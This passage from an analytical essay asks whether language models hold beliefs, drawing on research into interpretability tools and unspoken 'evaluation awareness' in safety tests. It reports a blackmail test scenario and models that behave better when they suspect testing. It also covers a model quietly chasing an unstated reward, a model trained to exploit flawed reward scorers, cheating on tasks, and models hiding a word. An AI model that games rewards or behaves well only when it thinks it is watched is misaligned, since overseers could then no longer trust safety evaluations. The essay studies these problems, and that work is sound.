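If the same holds for Claude, the J-space cannot contain its complete beliefs. To answer correctly who gave the treatment after processing "The doctor treated the nurse", a model needs some state that represents the whole proposition and affects its answer. That state is a far better candidate for the belief than the separate words "doctor", "treated" and "nurse". However, the J-space only approximates whatever workspace a model has, and the approximation may be worse in these smaller models than in Claude. Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest in their response to Anthropic that the real workspace may contain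 concepts that the lens cannot label, such as "a dog that acts" and "a dog that is acted on".

Butlin and colleagues also distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream in which those representations influence one another. They find strong evidence for the set but incomplete evidence for the stream. Accessible representations might reach the rest of the model by separate mechanisms, so that those useful for arithmetic have little effect on those useful for stories. A state that was easy to report but combined only with others on the same subject would have just one of Stich's two marks of belief, because its role in inference would be too narrow.

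### A search that begins with reportability

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the method nearly guarantees the main result. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that the lens picks out states by their tendency to produce words. The researchers then find that these states support verbal report, along with reasoning and generalisation, which he thinks naturally accompany verbal report. Hoel is criticising the use of this work as evidence about consciousness, but his objection also applies to belief.

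Hoel is right about report but less convincing about reasoning. A network could use one direction to say "spider" and another to look up the number of legs. The swaps show that the two are not separate in Claude, which the definition of the lens did not guarantee. Gurnee and colleagues also built probes for unspoken steps such as "spider" without using the lens, then split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder, as they had done with the concept vectors. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent, but only 6 percent when they clamped the J-space.

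The objection does rule out using the J-space to show that all of a model's beliefs are reportable, because the search excludes unreportable ones. To test that claim, researchers would first have to look for states that combine freely with others, whether or not the model can report them, and then check how many lie in the J-space. The probes for unspoken steps are a beginning, but each concerned a concept with an obvious name.

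It is also uncertain how far the findings extend beyond Claude. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5. In his response, Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked on Othello-GPT, describes trying to reproduce the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps affected the model's reports weakly, and his team reproduced the multilingual results. But on multi-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, and the experiments on arithmetic and poetry failed. Nanda thinks easy questions, a weaker model or his team's errors may explain these results, and he still accepts that models have some kind of working memory that the lens partly reveals.

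### Beliefs that need no report

Many functionalists would deny that a belief must be reportable. A dog that chases a squirrel up a tree and waits at the bottom can't report a belief, but it seems to believe the squirrel is up there, because its state arose from seeing the squirrel, combines with a desire to catch it and explains the waiting. Representationalists likewise ask whether a state has the right content and causal role, and speech is only one of many things a belief can cause. None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria mentions report.

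Report might matter more for a language model than for a dog, since nearly everything a model does is produce text. But a model can produce text that depends on a fact without stating that fact. Claude breaks its lines in the right place without giving their length, and an agent can write a program that works only if a file exists without mentioning the file. Dispositionalists would count such behaviour alongside what the model says about itself, so a model that acts on P but denies P when asked is another mixed case for them.

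A June 2026 study measured this kind of mismatch in decisions. Language models chose between two options that differed on several graded attributes, as a person might choose between flats rated for price and size. The researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier choices and used it to work out which attribute best explained each new choice. They also asked the language models which attribute had mattered most.

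A simple version of such a model gives each attribute a weight. Suppose price has a weight of 0.5 and size a weight of 0.3, and one flat is a point better on price while the other is two points better on size. The first flat gains 0.5 from price and the second gains 0.6 from size, so the second scores higher, and size explains the choice. Someone who knew only that price had the larger weight would give the wrong explanation.

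The fitted model predicted new choices well, so the decisions followed a pattern. But the language models' explanations only partly matched that pattern, as did those of a separate judge that worked from scores. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the prompt, hid particular attributes or used other statistical models. They call this "superficial belief", meaning that the models choose as if guided by definite priorities, but their explanations only partly identify those priorities.

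Some of the mismatches may be near ties, like 0.5 against 0.6, where naming either attribute is reasonable. A more basic problem is that the study's term fits its findings loosely. The weight a model gives to size is closer to a desire than a belief, because it reflects how much size matters to the choice rather than how large the flat is. The models could have had accurate, fully reportable beliefs about both flats and still misdescribed how much each attribute mattered to their choices. An interpretationist can still attribute these priorities to the models, because the choices support them better than the explanations do.

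## Unspoken recognition of being tested

A gap between what guides a model and what it reports matters most in safety tests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations where it could do harm. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it the means to blackmail him. If the model behaves well only because it thinks the situation is a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Models sometimes write down their suspicion, where testers can read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect it when the model doesn't write it down, using the tool that translates Claude's activations into English.

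### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The tool, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation, inserted in its prompt where a token would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, uses only this description to predict the original activation. If the prediction is accurate, the description must have contained enough information to identify the activation.

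Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description of $h$ and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of it. The researchers scale every activation to length 1. If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether that is small, they compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

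$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.32, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both parts on these guesses, paired with real activations, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer then learned by trial and error to write descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions.

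The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of one. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle or mention being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers have no record of what Opus believed, so they cannot tell whether this description is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make the model more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match.

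The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced a description for each token. Another language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers flagged a transcript if even one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often Claude showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. It was 16 percent on a test of whether Claude would do things like delete important files, although Claude never voiced a suspicion there. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of coding sessions inside Anthropic, but both were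 conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 percent on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

Next they steered the model along a direction computed from two prompts, one of which stated that the model was being tested. Adding the direction raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.

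They also had Claude rewrite test questions to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The rule that one description in 50 is enough makes the rates hard to interpret. If each description had an independent chance $q$ of referring to a test, the share of flagged transcripts would be

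$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

With $q$ at 0.35 percent, this comes to 16 percent, so a model could show that rate even if its activations hardly ever produce such a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rates are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure the model's credence.

By the same formula, a grader that wrongly flagged just 3 percent of ordinary descriptions would flag 78 percent of ordinary transcripts. The grader flagged only 4 percent of the coding sessions, so its false alarm rate on ordinary descriptions must be far below 3 percent.

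Missed cases are a bigger concern. On the blackmail test, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss one passage, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar pattern. Internal measures found clear awareness in 6.8 percent of the model's turns, nearly always without any written sign. The model wrote about being in a test in 1.1 percent of turns, but the internal measures found clear awareness in only about a quarter of those. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

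### Recognising the format of a test

Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" and "Consistent with swebench task format", are about the text rather than the model's situation. A retired teacher can recognise an exam-style question in a newspaper without believing she is sitting an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the main difficulty in designing the grader was separating references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. But a description can name a benchmark and still be only about where the question seems to come from.

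Comparing tests with real use doesn't show whether the tool detects recognition of being tested or just test-like text, because tests contain more of that text. Rewriting the chemistry problem has the same weakness, since it removes the exam format along with the evidence of a test. One comparison with real use is more informative because it included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. These resemble safety tests in subject matter, but the rate of detected recognition was low there too, so the tool isn't simply reacting to harmful topics.

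Researchers could check whether the tool detects the format of a test or the model's belief that it is being tested by using cases where the two differ. A student might paste in an old exam question and ask for help with homework, which looks like a test but isn't one. The model might also receive an ordinary-looking email after being told in its instructions that everything in the system is a simulation. If the tool flags the homework but not the email, it is detecting format.

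The description from the blackmail test looks more like a belief, because it is about what someone is doing to "me". Whether that thought was Opus's own depends on how the verbalizer produced the description.

### Reading or inferring

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can draw its own conclusions, which is also a long-standing worry about powerful probes. If an activation carries traces of an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, the verbalizer might itself infer that the story sounds contrived. Its initial training also taught it to imitate another model's guesses about what a model is thinking.

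Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle describe more than the activation encodes. They suspect this is less of a problem than when the model is asked afterwards whether it was in a test, because the verbalizer receives only one activation and not the whole text. The steering experiment supports them, since changing the model's internal state altered the descriptions while the test prompts stayed the same. But the steering direction came from a prompt about testing, so the experiment mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept of a test when researchers insert it into the model.

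Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim: to get high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in training. Without access to the training data, an AI investigator discovered the aim in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 percent without it. This result is useful for auditors, but it is weaker evidence that the tool reads a model's internal features, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku and so had the relevant knowledge in its own weights.

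Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests with checkable answers. In one, they asked Qwen3-8B which historical period a book excerpt came from. Qwen usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the excerpt. The verbalizer, the model that wrote the descriptions, had started as a copy of Qwen, so it probably drew on something in the activations that Qwen could not report.

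The researchers also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model did something. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, the researchers removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine the same thing from a description alone. Scores on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the tool helped much.

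Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effect of editing a prompt. This matters for safety tests, where the question is whether the model would have behaved differently if it had not suspected it was being tested.

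### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study of the method, found that for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens because recurring claims are more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, and nobody knows whether it also holds for claims about what the model thinks.

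The independent study retrained the tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different starting guesses. When every guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, further training soon removed that sentence, presumably because it didn't help identify any activation. The researchers then asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. After full training, the tool trained on these guesses explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the normal version, but 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training.

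One likely explanation is that most of the useful information is in the last paragraph of a description, which usually quotes the final token. Claude got that token right even when trying to be wrong. A tool trained only on last paragraphs explained 67 percent of the variance.

The philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the description is correct. A party guest can pick out the right man as "the one drinking a martini" even when his glass contains water. Similarly, "This is a safety test" might just help the reconstructor find activations typical of tense office dramas. The variance explained therefore can't show that a description is true. The objection is weaker against the comparisons between tests and real use, which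 don't rely on reconstruction, though a phrase that merely marks office dramas would also appear more often in tests.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published in July 2026, addresses the same problem by checking separately whether the activation supports each claim in a description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the training so that the tool predicts the range of activations that would fit a description rather than a single one. This slowed the growth of invented content in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models without making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made such claims much more accurate. However, a verbalizer could learn to describe checkable facts accurately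 and still invent thoughts.

There is independent evidence that the tool detects something real in a model's activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had the tool describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. A hidden word is a much simpler target than a suspicion of being tested, which involves a whole proposition and can be weak or strong.

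### Whether the recognition guides action

A belief that a scenario is a test should affect what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this effect in a related case where a model seemed to act on an unspoken view about its reward. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but its instructions included a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number. Opus always gave an odd number without that line. When the line was included, it nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did.

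The researchers took the description at the last character of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that it now stated that even numbers were penalised. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered along the difference, adding it only at that character:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{penalty}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{reward}})$$

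Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and the direction is an average over five descriptions. The push made odd answers much more common, and pushing in a random direction had less effect. The edit only swapped "reward" for "penalty", so it cannot have worked by directly making the words for odd numbers more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's "latent belief about the situation".

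The result fits that conclusion, but a direction for "penalty" might also make a model generally more cautious, and a cautious model might do what the user asked. Steering along a direction built from an unrelated sentence about penalties would test this better than a random direction does. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Opus.

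*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides more direct evidence about tests. When the researchers removed representations that the Jacobian lens had revealed during safety tests, such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not before. This suggests that recognising the test had been holding the behaviour back, which is the kind of effect needed to meet the use criterion. But removing "fake" may also disturb other uses the model has for the concept, such as spotting a forged document.

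A simpler way to study the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

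Fable 5.2 evidently acts on this information when it has it. The large drop also suggests that it was not already acting on a firm belief that it was being tested, even though the task was an obvious trap. Its predecessor presumably understood the sentence just as well, so representing "this is a test" is not enough to produce the behaviour. A functionalist can explain the difference by the models' desires, since a model that wants to look good will stop cheating when it learns of a test, while one that cares only about finishing the task may carry on.

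### What recent system cards report

Developers publish system cards to report what they found when testing a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. It describes an AI investigator that looked for differences between transcripts and descriptions of the model's activations, mostly in transcripts from an early version of the model that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

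In some cases the model seemed to recognise a test, wrote nothing about it and behaved well. In others it seemed to recognise that the testers were checking whether it would refuse a request, but still complied. One conversation simulated months of emotional support for a user who had become dependent on the model. Nothing in it mentioned grading, but in one description the text was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", which was true. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the whole scenario was a role-play.

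The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, reports evaluation awareness in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These rates follow a stricter rule than the one based on 50 tokens. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a transcript counts only if it scores 6 or more. A score that high requires internal evidence connecting the recognition to a specific choice the model made.

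That rule comes closer to measuring a belief, because it requires an effect as well as content. But the judge infers the effect from the investigator's findings, and Karvonen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such evidence shows what the model would otherwise have done. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The figures also don't measure how much the awareness matters, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The card gives little or no estimate of whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it recognises a test, or by how much. Anthropic could estimate this by rerunning the same tests with the recognition suppressed and comparing the model's behaviour.
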